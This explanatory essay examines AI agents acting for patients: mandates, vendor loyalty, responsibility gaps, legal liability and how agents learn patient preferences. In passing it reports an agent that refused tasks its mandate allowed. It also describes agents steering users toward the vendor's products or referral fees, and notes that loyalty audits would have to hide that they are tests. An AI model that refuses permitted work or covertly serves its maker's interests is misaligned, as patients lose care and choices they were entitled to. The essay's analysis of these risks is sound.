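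A written mandate can also make an agent too cautious. Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, under a contract and an authorisation file. An AI judge passed its behaviour in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios, and one recurring fault was refusing tasks that its mandate allowed. Newer models may be better at this. But if Frank's agent declined to hold a bed because it wasn't sure it was allowed to, he could lose the bed, just as he would if the agent had given it away.

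Some decisions can't wait for Frank to answer. If a bed comes free at midnight and the centre wants a reply within ten minutes, he has to have decided beforehand. He could authorise the agent to accept any bed that his surgeon has cleared and that costs less than a limit he has set, as long as he can still cancel in the morning. This satisfies the middle view, which doesn't require live approval of every act, but it works only for situations that somebody foresaw.

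Competition is a harder problem. An agent that skips the checks will be faster and cheaper, and it may get the bed while Frank's agent waits for him to wake up. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that regulators would have to require everyone to make some checks, including in the handling of health data. They also worry that safety could become a luxury if thorough checking is expensive, so they want a minimum standard of reliability for all users. Without one, the patients with the least money would get the agents most likely to make mistakes.

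### Whether companies will make loyal agents

Meeting these conditions also depends on companies whose interests may differ from the patient's. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted duties of loyalty. The terms mostly leave the user with the risk of relying on the output, and paying for a better subscription generally doesn't change that.

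Genasci Smith and colleagues give Amazon's shopping agent as an example of the conflict. It can buy from competitors' websites on a customer's behalf, but Amazon gains by keeping her in its app, recording what she buys and perhaps steering her towards its advertisers. Amazon doesn't tell her how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. Zocdoc's booking fees create a similar conflict in healthcare, which is harder for a patient to notice than for a shopper because she will rarely find out how another doctor would have treated her.

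Disclosure alone won't solve this. Even if the company discloses that it earns referral fees, Frank can't tell whether a fee affected the choice of his bed. He would need to see the options that the agent rejected, have time to compare them and have another agent to switch to. Lawsuits are also a weak remedy because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, users can't see the steering, and each of them usually loses too little to make a claim worthwhile.

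Outsiders could test an agent's loyalty, however. An auditor could give the agent the same patient and the same beds twice, once with a referral fee for one of the beds and once without. If the agent switches its recommendation to the bed with the fee, it is disloyal, regardless of its terms. Greenwood's evaluation checked whether vendor payments influenced the agent, and the model passed every time. But the check applied to only three of the 47 scenarios, and an agent that gave in to such payments half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. A useful audit would need hundreds of cases, and the auditor would have to disguise them so that the agent couldn't tell it was being tested.

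Companies accept duties of this kind when their customers insist. Greenwood points out that companies selling software to lawyers commonly agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the lawyers could lose the legal protection for what their clients tell them. Hospitals could make a similar demand by dealing only with patients' agents whose makers accept a duty of loyalty to the patient. But hospitals have less reason to insist than lawyers, since a loyal agent might respond to the $16,000 package for Frank's operation and recovery by finding him a $3,000 bed somewhere else.

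## Who answers when the agent gets it wrong?

Even a loyal agent with a well-written mandate will sometimes make mistakes. If an agent moves Frank out of hospital too early and his leg becomes infected, he will want to know who is to blame. According to an influential argument, nobody may be to blame, even though a person who made the same decision would be.

### How blame runs out

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary machines. He thinks a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. An operating manual normally settles who had that control, because it describes what the user should expect. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, its owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

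Machines that learn upset this division:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns in use acquires behaviour that its maker never wrote and its operator can't inspect.
3. Neither of them can therefore foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame either of them for it.

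Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, at the expense of more false alarms. A false diagnosis can cause a healthy patient great distress and expense, yet Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could. Having an expert check every result would defeat the program's purpose, since it is meant for clinics that don't have one.

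The example fits the argument poorly. The designers chose to accept more false alarms, so they knew that some healthy patients would get a cancer diagnosis, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out errors, but several of his critics think it is enough for responsibility. Many current agents also run on models whose weights stay fixed after training, so the second step isn't literally true of them. Their makers still can't predict every answer, which is probably enough for his argument.

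In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers whether the machine itself could take the blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and he thinks that once it learns from experience, they are no more responsible for it than parents are for their adult children. The commanding officer sent it out but didn't choose the target. The machine can't sensibly be blamed either, because blame makes sense only if punishment does, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do.

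Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because they owe even their enemies a person who accepts responsibility for each death. Medicine doesn't require this. Patients sometimes die of rare drug reactions that are nobody's fault, and doctors go on prescribing the drugs because they help far more people than they harm. So even if medical agents create responsibility gaps, that alone doesn't show that hospitals shouldn't use them.

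### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also weaken other kinds of responsibility, and they distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap arises when people do something wrong but have a good excuse, for instance because none of them could have predicted what the system would do.
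- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own decisions to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
- A public accountability gap arises when public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens. Software moves discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Some contractors that ran welfare software for American states couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes.
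- An active responsibility gap arises before anything goes wrong. The people who design, manage or use a system don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or they lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

A hospital can close one of these gaps and leave another open. If its agent accurately explained every transfer, doctors could pass the explanations on to patients but might still be unable to predict the agent's next mistake. Conversely, a manager who knows that an agent is unpredictable and lets it move frail patients anyway may be culpable even if nobody can explain what it did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think that explainable software is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to close the gaps. They also point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision.

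Clinics like the one Matthias described now exist. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can read chest X-rays without a radiologist. An early study there found that the software would rate a random patient with tuberculosis as more likely to have the disease than a random patient without it 84 per cent of the time. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients aren't told that software read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask a person to check it. If the software misses the disease, a patient may go home untreated and infect other people.

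They think accountability usually stays with a clinician who reviews the result, and becomes unclear when no clinician does. Someone decided to run the screening without telling patients or giving them a way to get a second opinion, and could change that without changing the program, so the problem has little to do with unpredictable software. It is a gap in active responsibility, and the people who left it open may well be culpable.

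### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever chose to delegate knew the agent might make mistakes and accepted the risk. If the first step of Matthias's argument requires people to foresee the particular harm, this reply contradicts it. Sparrow accepts the reply for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, although he couldn't have known it would. Sparrow rejects the reply only for weapons that really choose their own targets, acting on something like their own beliefs and values. Today's medical agents are probably closer to the artillery, in which case the hospital is responsible for them on his account.

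But people can accept a risk without deserving blame when things go wrong. If a patient consents to an operation that kills 2 in 100 patients, and dies even though the surgeon made no mistakes, the surgeon should explain to his family what happened, but she has done nothing wrong. The reply shows who has to answer for an agent's mistakes, but not who is to blame, which depends on whether the risk was reasonable. It also covers only people who had a choice, which excludes a nurse whose hospital installed the agent over the weekend.

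Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the third step's claim that nobody has control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave the order and wouldn't if she didn't. A commander may not control which people an autonomous drone attacks, but he controls whether there is a risk of a wrongful attack at all. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to support the commander's responsibility, at least in part. That responsibility may only require him to explain himself and perhaps apologise.

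This works less well in a hospital, because Himmelreich limits his claim to cases in which using the machine carries a risk of harm and not using it doesn't. Human discharge planners also make mistakes, so not using the agent carries a risk too. Suppose they transfer 3 patients in 100 too early and the agent would do this to only 2. A manager who introduces the agent reduces an existing risk by a third. She controls which system makes the mistakes and ought to be able to defend her choice to the 2 patients it harms, but it would be odd to blame her for making patients safer.

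In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that there may be gaps but doubts the argument's assumption that they are a serious problem. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what risks it poses. If it injures someone, she is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. Autonomy therefore doesn't excuse carelessness or malice, and a gap can open only when everyone has taken due care. Since careless people still face blame and claims for damages, the gaps don't remove anyone's reason to be careful.

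Königs deliberately sets aside harms with many contributors, so his engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone. But in Frank's treatment, each contributor could assume that somebody else was checking for infection. It is also unclear what due care requires. Replying to an earlier argument that compared AI to bridges, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it is still an open question whether standards of reasonable care can be set for AI as they are for bridges. They add that engineers shouldn't set these standards alone.

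Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody can consistently accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them. This is partly a dispute about the word "gap". If it means that blame is due and nobody fairly bears it, something is missing by definition. Königs uses the word only to mean that nobody is to blame because the system acted autonomously, which leaves open whether that is bad. Danaher welcomes some gaps because they spare people the burden of tragic choices.

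Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new kinds of entity, so he rejects the assumption that machines must be excluded. People can criticise, correct or switch off an agent that performs badly, but Frank might still want an apology from someone capable of regret.

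Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either nobody is to blame for a harm, as with many accidents, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think we should ask instead whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This seems the most useful way to approach medical agents, because a hospital can measure how often its agent makes mistakes and compare that with its staff. But it doesn't settle how to divide the blame when the risk was too high and five organisations or people contributed to it.

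### Blame in the wrong place

Even when someone is to blame, people may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human. She compares this human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

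One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control-room operators received much of the blame. An indicator light had misled them by going out when the system signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more recent case, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The car's sensing system failed, but prosecutors charged the operator on board and not the company. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she bore some blame. But her guilt doesn't excuse Uber's choice to rely on one person to watch an automated car for hours and catch its rare mistakes.

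Blame can also be hard to assign inside an organisation. In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that separates the people who make decisions from those affected by them, so that complaints don't reach anyone who can change anything. Either a rule book or a computer can create this separation. Mrs. Jones encountered it when she phoned her insurer. Frank's sister might too, if the ward told her that the system had arranged the transfer and if the company that sold the system would speak only to the hospital.

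A crumple zone puts too much blame on one person and a sink puts too little on anyone, but both can leave the agent's error uncorrected. If the hospital disciplines a nurse or loses the complaint, it may never find out that its agent doesn't account for infection risk, and the agent will keep making the same mistake.

### Tracing Frank's infection

Suppose the hospital's agent now has permission to arrange transfers by itself once the patient agrees to the cost. A vendor built the agent on a general-purpose language model from another company. Frank's surgeon writes in the notes that Frank should stay on the ward until his blood glucose is stable. The model leaves this instruction out of its summary, and the agent offers Frank the aged-care centre for $3,000. He accepts. The surgeon gets a message that reads only "transfer arranged". The centre doesn't monitor Frank's glucose, and four days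 later his wound is infected.

The vendor warns in its manual that summaries can omit clinical instructions and that the agent doesn't assess infection risk. A hospital manager read the warning but allowed automatic transfers because the wards were full.

| Party | What it controlled | What it foresaw | How it could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Whether to accept the cheaper bed | The saving, but not the added risk | By refusing, if someone had told him about the risk |
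| Surgeon | The instruction in the notes | That diabetes raises the risk of infection | By phoning the ward after the message arrived |
| Hospital | Which transfers the agent could make alone | That the agent could miss instructions | By requiring a doctor's approval for patients with diabetes |
| Vendor | What the agent checked and what its messages showed | That summaries could omit instructions | By blocking transfers until the agent had checked the full notes |
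| Model developer | The model's training and the published information about its limits | That the model sometimes leaves things out | By making omissions rarer, though it couldn't rule them out |

Frank isn't to blame. He agreed to a price without knowing about the risk that came with it, so the hospital can't reasonably say that he chose the outcome.

The surgeon is the most likely moral crumple zone, because her name is on the notes and a record shows that she received the message. She could have phoned, and if she had time and guessed what had happened, she deserves some blame. But she had given the right instruction, and nothing in the message suggested that the agent had missed it. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of responsibility gaps in medical AI reveals something about the obligations clinicians have independently of AI. The surgeon's duty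 to look after Frank predates the agent and continues after the agent takes over his transfer, but what she can do to fulfil it depends on what the hospital's systems let her see.

The hospital deserves the most blame. It knew about the weakness but chose to keep diabetic patients in the automatic system because it needed beds. The manager's choice was careless because a missed instruction was especially dangerous for these patients, but it wasn't malicious, since delaying transfers from full wards can harm other patients.

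The vendor also deserves blame, because it sold an agent that could move patients after reading only a summary of their notes. The vendor's warning to the hospital reduces its share of the blame but doesn't remove it, since a safer design was available. The model developer deserves less blame because it was further from the harm, didn't know that anyone would use its model to discharge patients, and was open about the model's limits. It would deserve much more if it had advertised the model as reliable for clinical notes while hiding tests that showed otherwise.

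There is no culpability gap in this version, although the agent acted alone and nobody foresaw Frank's particular infection. A gap would arise if the vendor had built in a check of the full notes, the hospital had tested it on 5,000 old cases without finding a missed instruction, and the agent had then missed Frank's for a reason nobody could have anticipated. Everyone would have taken reasonable care, yet a human planner who overlooked the same note would probably deserve blame. This is the sort of case Matthias had in mind. It seems possible, but it supports a much narrower claim than that nobody is responsible for what learning machines do.

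Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose that, in such cases in health care, the people and organisations involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. The hospital could appoint a doctor to explain the mistake to Frank, apologise and make sure the agent's check is improved. This would close the accountability gap without pretending that the doctor did something wrong. It works only if she has the power to change the system, since otherwise the hospital has just chosen in advance someone to blame for mistakes she can't prevent.

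### When an agent makes a contract

The law usually attributes an agent's commitments to whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. If Frank's agent and the aged-care centre's agent agree on a bed, Frank may have to pay for it without having seen the terms.

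Under the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction, if the agent gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. This would help Frank if he typed "30 days" instead of "3" on the centre's website. It doesn't clearly help him if his own agent makes the error, because the rule refers to errors by individuals.

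Courts have also had to decide what a program's user knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange allowed a customer's trading software to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the customer had taken advantage of an obvious mistake. Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, and in 2020 it held that the exchange had broken its contract. This approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is less helpful for a language-model agent negotiating over hospital beds, which its developer may never have thought about.

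The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a template that countries can adopt, suggests a different test. One side can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the first side knew or should have known that the other couldn't reasonably have expected it. If Frank's agent offered $30,000 for a $3,000 bed, the centre would have to realise that something was wrong. If the agent offered $3,600, Frank would probably have to pay.

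Companies also answer for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

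The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rested on negligence, not on a contract made by the chatbot. But the reasoning would apply easily to a hospital whose agent wrongly told Frank that his insurance covered the aged-care centre. He would have a harder case if the agent had warned him to confirm this with his insurer.

### Suing over harm

Physical harm raises harder questions than a misquoted price, and legislators have begun to address them. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it, so the law removes only the part of the excuse Matthias described that concerns control.

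The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further for injured people. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. Frank could use these rules to claim for his infection, but not for an agent overpaying for his bed, because they don't cover purely financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier.

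American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbots. She also allowed claims against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters for companies whose models run inside other companies' agents. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether either company had done anything wrong.

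Frank might lose a lawsuit even though the hospital was careless. Suppose 4 in 100 patients like him get an infection on the ward and 6 in 100 get one after an early transfer. If the transfer never prevents an infection, 4 of those 6 patients would have become ill anyway, so the chance that the transfer caused Frank's infection is 2 in 6, or about 33 per cent. Civil courts generally require more than 50 per cent, which the chance exceeds only when the transfer more than doubles the risk. Some courts award partial damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, but others would give him nothing. Frank could try to show that his own case was worse than average, for instance because his glucose rose sharply after the move.

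Conversely, someone can owe compensation without being to blame. Under the European rules, the vendor could owe Frank damages for a defective agent even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Königs makes a similar point about morality, that it may be fair to require someone to pay for harm she caused even if she doesn't deserve blame. Such a rule also makes practical sense, because Frank needs the money for treatment whoever was at fault, and a vendor can insure against the cost and spread it over thousands of hospitals.

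This kind of liability can close the compensation gap quickly, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that knowing who pays doesn't settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. A rich company may treat damages as a running cost. Courts usually act only after someone can prove harm, so they would miss a hospital that took the same risk with 50 diabetic patients and happened to harm none of them.

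A patient may win a claim and still learn very little about what went wrong. Moffatt got his money, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal didn't need any to decide the case. If Frank's hospital settled and kept the details confidential, he could pay for his treatment without learning that the agent had missed his surgeon's instruction. Other hospitals that use the same agent wouldn't learn it either. A settlement could instead require the hospital and the vendor to investigate the transfer, give Frank the findings and warn the other hospitals, even if no one admitted fault.

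## Can an agent know and weigh what a patient values?

Frank got an infection because the agent missed an instruction in his notes. An agent can also get every fact right and still choose badly because it is wrong about what the patient wants. It has to find out what she cares about and weigh those things against each other when no option offers all of them. Most designs weigh them with a single score, like the one in Frank's case, which depended on a weight that nobody had asked him to provide. If no single score can express what a patient wants, an agent that uses one could learn her preferences perfectly and still misrepresent them.

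### What one more question is worth

*Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) tried to explain why so few negotiating programs were used outside the laboratory. One reason it gave was that a program needs to know what its user wants, but users soon tire of questions. It suggested asking questions during the negotiation instead of only at the start, and only when the program expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify bothering the user.

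Suppose the woman who needs a new knee has an agent that must choose between the rehabilitation bed and home visits. The agent estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would prefer the bed, and it scores the wrong choice as 5 points worse for her than the right one. If it picks the bed without asking, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. A question that settles the matter is therefore worth 1.5 points, and the agent should ask it as long as the bother to her is less than that. If the estimate were 95 per cent, the question would be worth only 0.25 points, but it would still be worth 1 point if the wrong choice were 20 points worse.

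This works only if the agent judges its own certainty well. An agent that is 95 per cent sure but right only 70 per cent of the time will skip questions it ought to ask. It also can't ask about anything missing from its description of the problem. If its description of her flat leaves out the stairs, it won't find out that she dreads them.

Baarslag and colleagues also doubt that people have fixed preferences that a program could extract. Someone's preference between two outcomes can reverse when they are described as losses instead of gains. The woman might accept home visits if told that nine in ten patients manage well at home, but refuse them if told that one in ten doesn't. An insurer's agent could choose whichever wording gets the answer the insurer prefers. A duty of loyalty would forbid that, but even a loyal agent has to choose some wording. It could ask both ways and, if her answers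 differ, show her both figures and let her think it over.

### What language models have changed

Agents in 2017 typically learned preferences by asking users to rate possible deals or compare two of them, and experts had to translate people's interests into terms the program could handle. A patient can now tell a language-model agent in her own words that she dreads the stairs, and the agent can work out that this affects where she should recover and ask a sensible follow-up question. This makes it much easier to ask patients about their preferences, but the agent may still learn the wrong thing from the answers.

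In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic cancer patients, whose answers the researchers generated from those of real patients. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of that patient's other choices, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five answers to 64 per cent with ten and then levelled off, so an agent that asked many more than ten questions would burden the patient for little gain in accuracy.

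GPT-4 did better on kidney transplants. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 conference study by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences, who chose between kidneys that differed in how long they would last and how soon they would arrive. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5 per cent of choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80 per cent after seeing five. Since seeing one choice was enough for most of that accuracy, the model may have relied largely on what patients generally want.

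The kidney study also can't show whether a score can express a patient's preferences. The researchers generated the choices from a statistical model that gives each patient a set of weights, so weights could describe every synthetic patient's preferences, which may not be true of real patients.

Language models can also fail to use what a person has told them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 examples of an individual's moral decisions and found little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples got 82 per cent right, or 76 per cent in the version of the task that allowed indecision, so the examples contained enough information. A sensible design might use a language model to talk to the patient and a simpler statistical model to track her preferences.

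Even an agent that has understood a preference may not act on it. In the pilot by Basu, four models always acknowledged what the patient wanted but changed their recommendations only modestly. When a patient's statement should have made the recommended treatment more or less aggressive, DeepSeek-R1 moved in the expected direction every time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 62.5 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it reasoned made its recommendations slightly less responsive to them, and making it score each treatment against those values made them slightly more responsive, but neither effect was statistically significant. These figures are rough because the pilot used only two cases, but they are a good reason not to be reassured when an agent begins by repeating what the patient said. A better check is to change the stated preference and see whether the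 plan changes too.

### Goods with no common measure

Suppose the agent has learned exactly what the woman cares about. She wants to go on living by herself and to walk at her daughter's wedding without pain. These goods may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Dollars and euros have an exchange rate, but there may be none between independence and freedom from pain.

Two options may not be equally good even when neither is better. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one of them. Suppose a patient can't say whether she would rather have an early operation by a less practised team or a later one by a better team. If the two were equally good, taking $50 off the price of one should make her prefer it. If she still can't say which she prefers, they weren't equally good. A preference function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and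 two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

The test isn't conclusive. She may not have worked out what she wants yet, in which case more thought would produce an answer. People also trade things that seem incomparable, for instance when they accept a small risk of dying under anaesthetic to relieve a painful knee. But her eventual choice doesn't show that she was comparing two amounts of the same thing, or that the agent could have worked out her choice in advance.

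How an agent handles such conflicts matters most when a patient says that something isn't negotiable. Suppose the woman tells her agent that she refuses any loss of independence. Many patients feel strongly about this. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as equal to or worse than death.

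The table gives invented figures for three plans. The independence score starts at 10 and loses a point for each percentage point of risk that she will need daily care a year later. Independence has a weight of 0.6, and pain relief and cost have 0.2 each.

| Plan | Risk of needing daily care | Independence | Pain relief | Cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, then rehabilitation centre | 2.0% | 8.0 | 9 | 5 | 7.6 |
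| Operation, then home visits | 3.0% | 7.0 | 9 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Exercise and painkillers, no operation | 1.9% | 8.1 | 3 | 10 | 7.5 |

Home visits score highest in a weighted sum, even though they carry the highest risk to her independence and she gave independence three times the weight of anything else. The money she saves offsets the risk to the independence she refused to give up. If pain relief and cost kept equal weights, the rehabilitation centre would come out ahead only if she gave independence a weight above about 0.71, which she could hardly have known when she set the weight.

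Absolute exclusion gives a score of minus infinity to any plan that breaks her rule. Taken literally, the rule excludes all three plans, since even doing nothing carries some risk. Someone therefore has to set a limit, and how well the exclusion protects her depends on that person's choice. If the agent excludes plans with a risk above 2.5 per cent, it rejects home visits, and the rehabilitation centre has the best remaining total. If the limit is 3 per cent, it excludes none of the plans, and home visits again have the best total.

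With ranked priorities, the agent compares the plans on independence first and considers pain and cost only to break a tie. It chooses no operation, because the risk to the patient's independence is 1.9 per cent without the operation and 2.0 per cent with it. The patient would stay in pain to avoid an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, which is probably smaller than the error in the estimates. The agent could treat such small differences as ties, but someone would have to set the threshold.

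The same sentence from the patient has led to three different plans, and it isn't clear what she meant by it. If she meant that she won't let strangers look after her for two weeks, the rehabilitation centre is ruled out. If she meant that she never wants to move into a care home, two weeks at the centre may be the best way to avoid that. An agent can ask her which she meant, and few questions are more worth asking. If she finds the remaining plans hard to compare, the agent can explain the differences and leave the choice to her.

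### When the patient can't answer

An agent can't ask a patient who is in a coma or has advanced dementia what she wants. Somebody else has to work out what she would have wanted, which is the hardest test of whether anyone, human or software, can know another person's values. Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient appointed, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made.

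Surrogates often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarised 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates predicted about 68 per cent of their answers correctly. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

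Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* overstates the problem when it describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, since random guessing would answer a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand helps someone else predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites other research with similar results. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with markedly better predictions. Perhaps the benefit depends on whether the pair discussed the situation that later came up.

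Shalowitz and colleagues then tried predicting patients' wishes without any personal knowledge of them. Their rule was that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. The rule matched patients' wishes in 78.5 per cent of cases, about as often as surrogates did in the same scenarios (78.4 per cent). These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68 per cent.

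Such a rule fails patients who disagree with the majority. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 per cent of American adults wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A program that assumed everyone had this preference would be wrong about the remaining quarter, some of whom may have religious reasons for wanting treatment.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting a patient's preferences with a language model given extra training on material she had produced, such as her social media posts. Wendler, who helped devise the population rule, is a co-author. If the predictor worked, it could identify a patient who wants treatment when most people like her don't.

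*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that such a model faces a dilemma. If the patient left clear evidence of her wishes, her doctors and family can read it for themselves, with more of its context. If she didn't, the model has nothing personal to base its prediction on. The dilemma is less convincing when a patient has left only hints, scattered through thousands of messages that no family could read in the hours before a decision. A program could find the relevant messages and show them to her daughter, who could then judge whether her mother was serious or joking. That would be safer than giving the daughter only a prediction.

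*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends predicting patients' preferences by pointing to decisions for which medicine has no single best answer. Doctors could choose a treatment that was clearly better, but otherwise the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks, and surrogates find it stressful to guess.

Accuracy figures for language models don't yet settle this dispute. Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's 70.5 per cent accuracy in predicting choices of cancer treatment as comparable to surrogates' accuracy, but the tasks were very different. GPT-4 saw 28 of the patient's own choices between treatments with stated survival times and prices. A surrogate usually has to predict a decision about life support from years of ordinary conversation. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, but comparing them with surrogates would require giving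 both the same test.

Any prediction from old material also assumes that the patient hasn't changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable but those of about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Medical records can also misstate what patients want, and an agent trained on such records would learn those mistakes. In one study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, the care orders on file matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2 per cent of the time.

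Surrogates seem willing to use predictions of what a patient would choose. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what she would have chosen. Surrogates wanted to control how a prediction was used, and some worried that it could become a reason to refuse expensive care.

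### An agent trained to speak for one person

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained an agent to represent them. They picked the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. For each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, they then decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, gave its recommendation and reasons only after they had decided. The researchers added the participants' comments to the agent's instructions for the next scenario.

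Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those 65, the participant had first chosen the opposite of what the agent recommended, then switched. The agent had therefore matched only 56 of the 75 original choices, or about 75 per cent. Giving every participant the group's most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53. This comparison favours the popular answer, which nobody could have known beforehand, and the sample is too small for a difference of three to mean much. Still, the result suggests that the agent's information about each participant added little.

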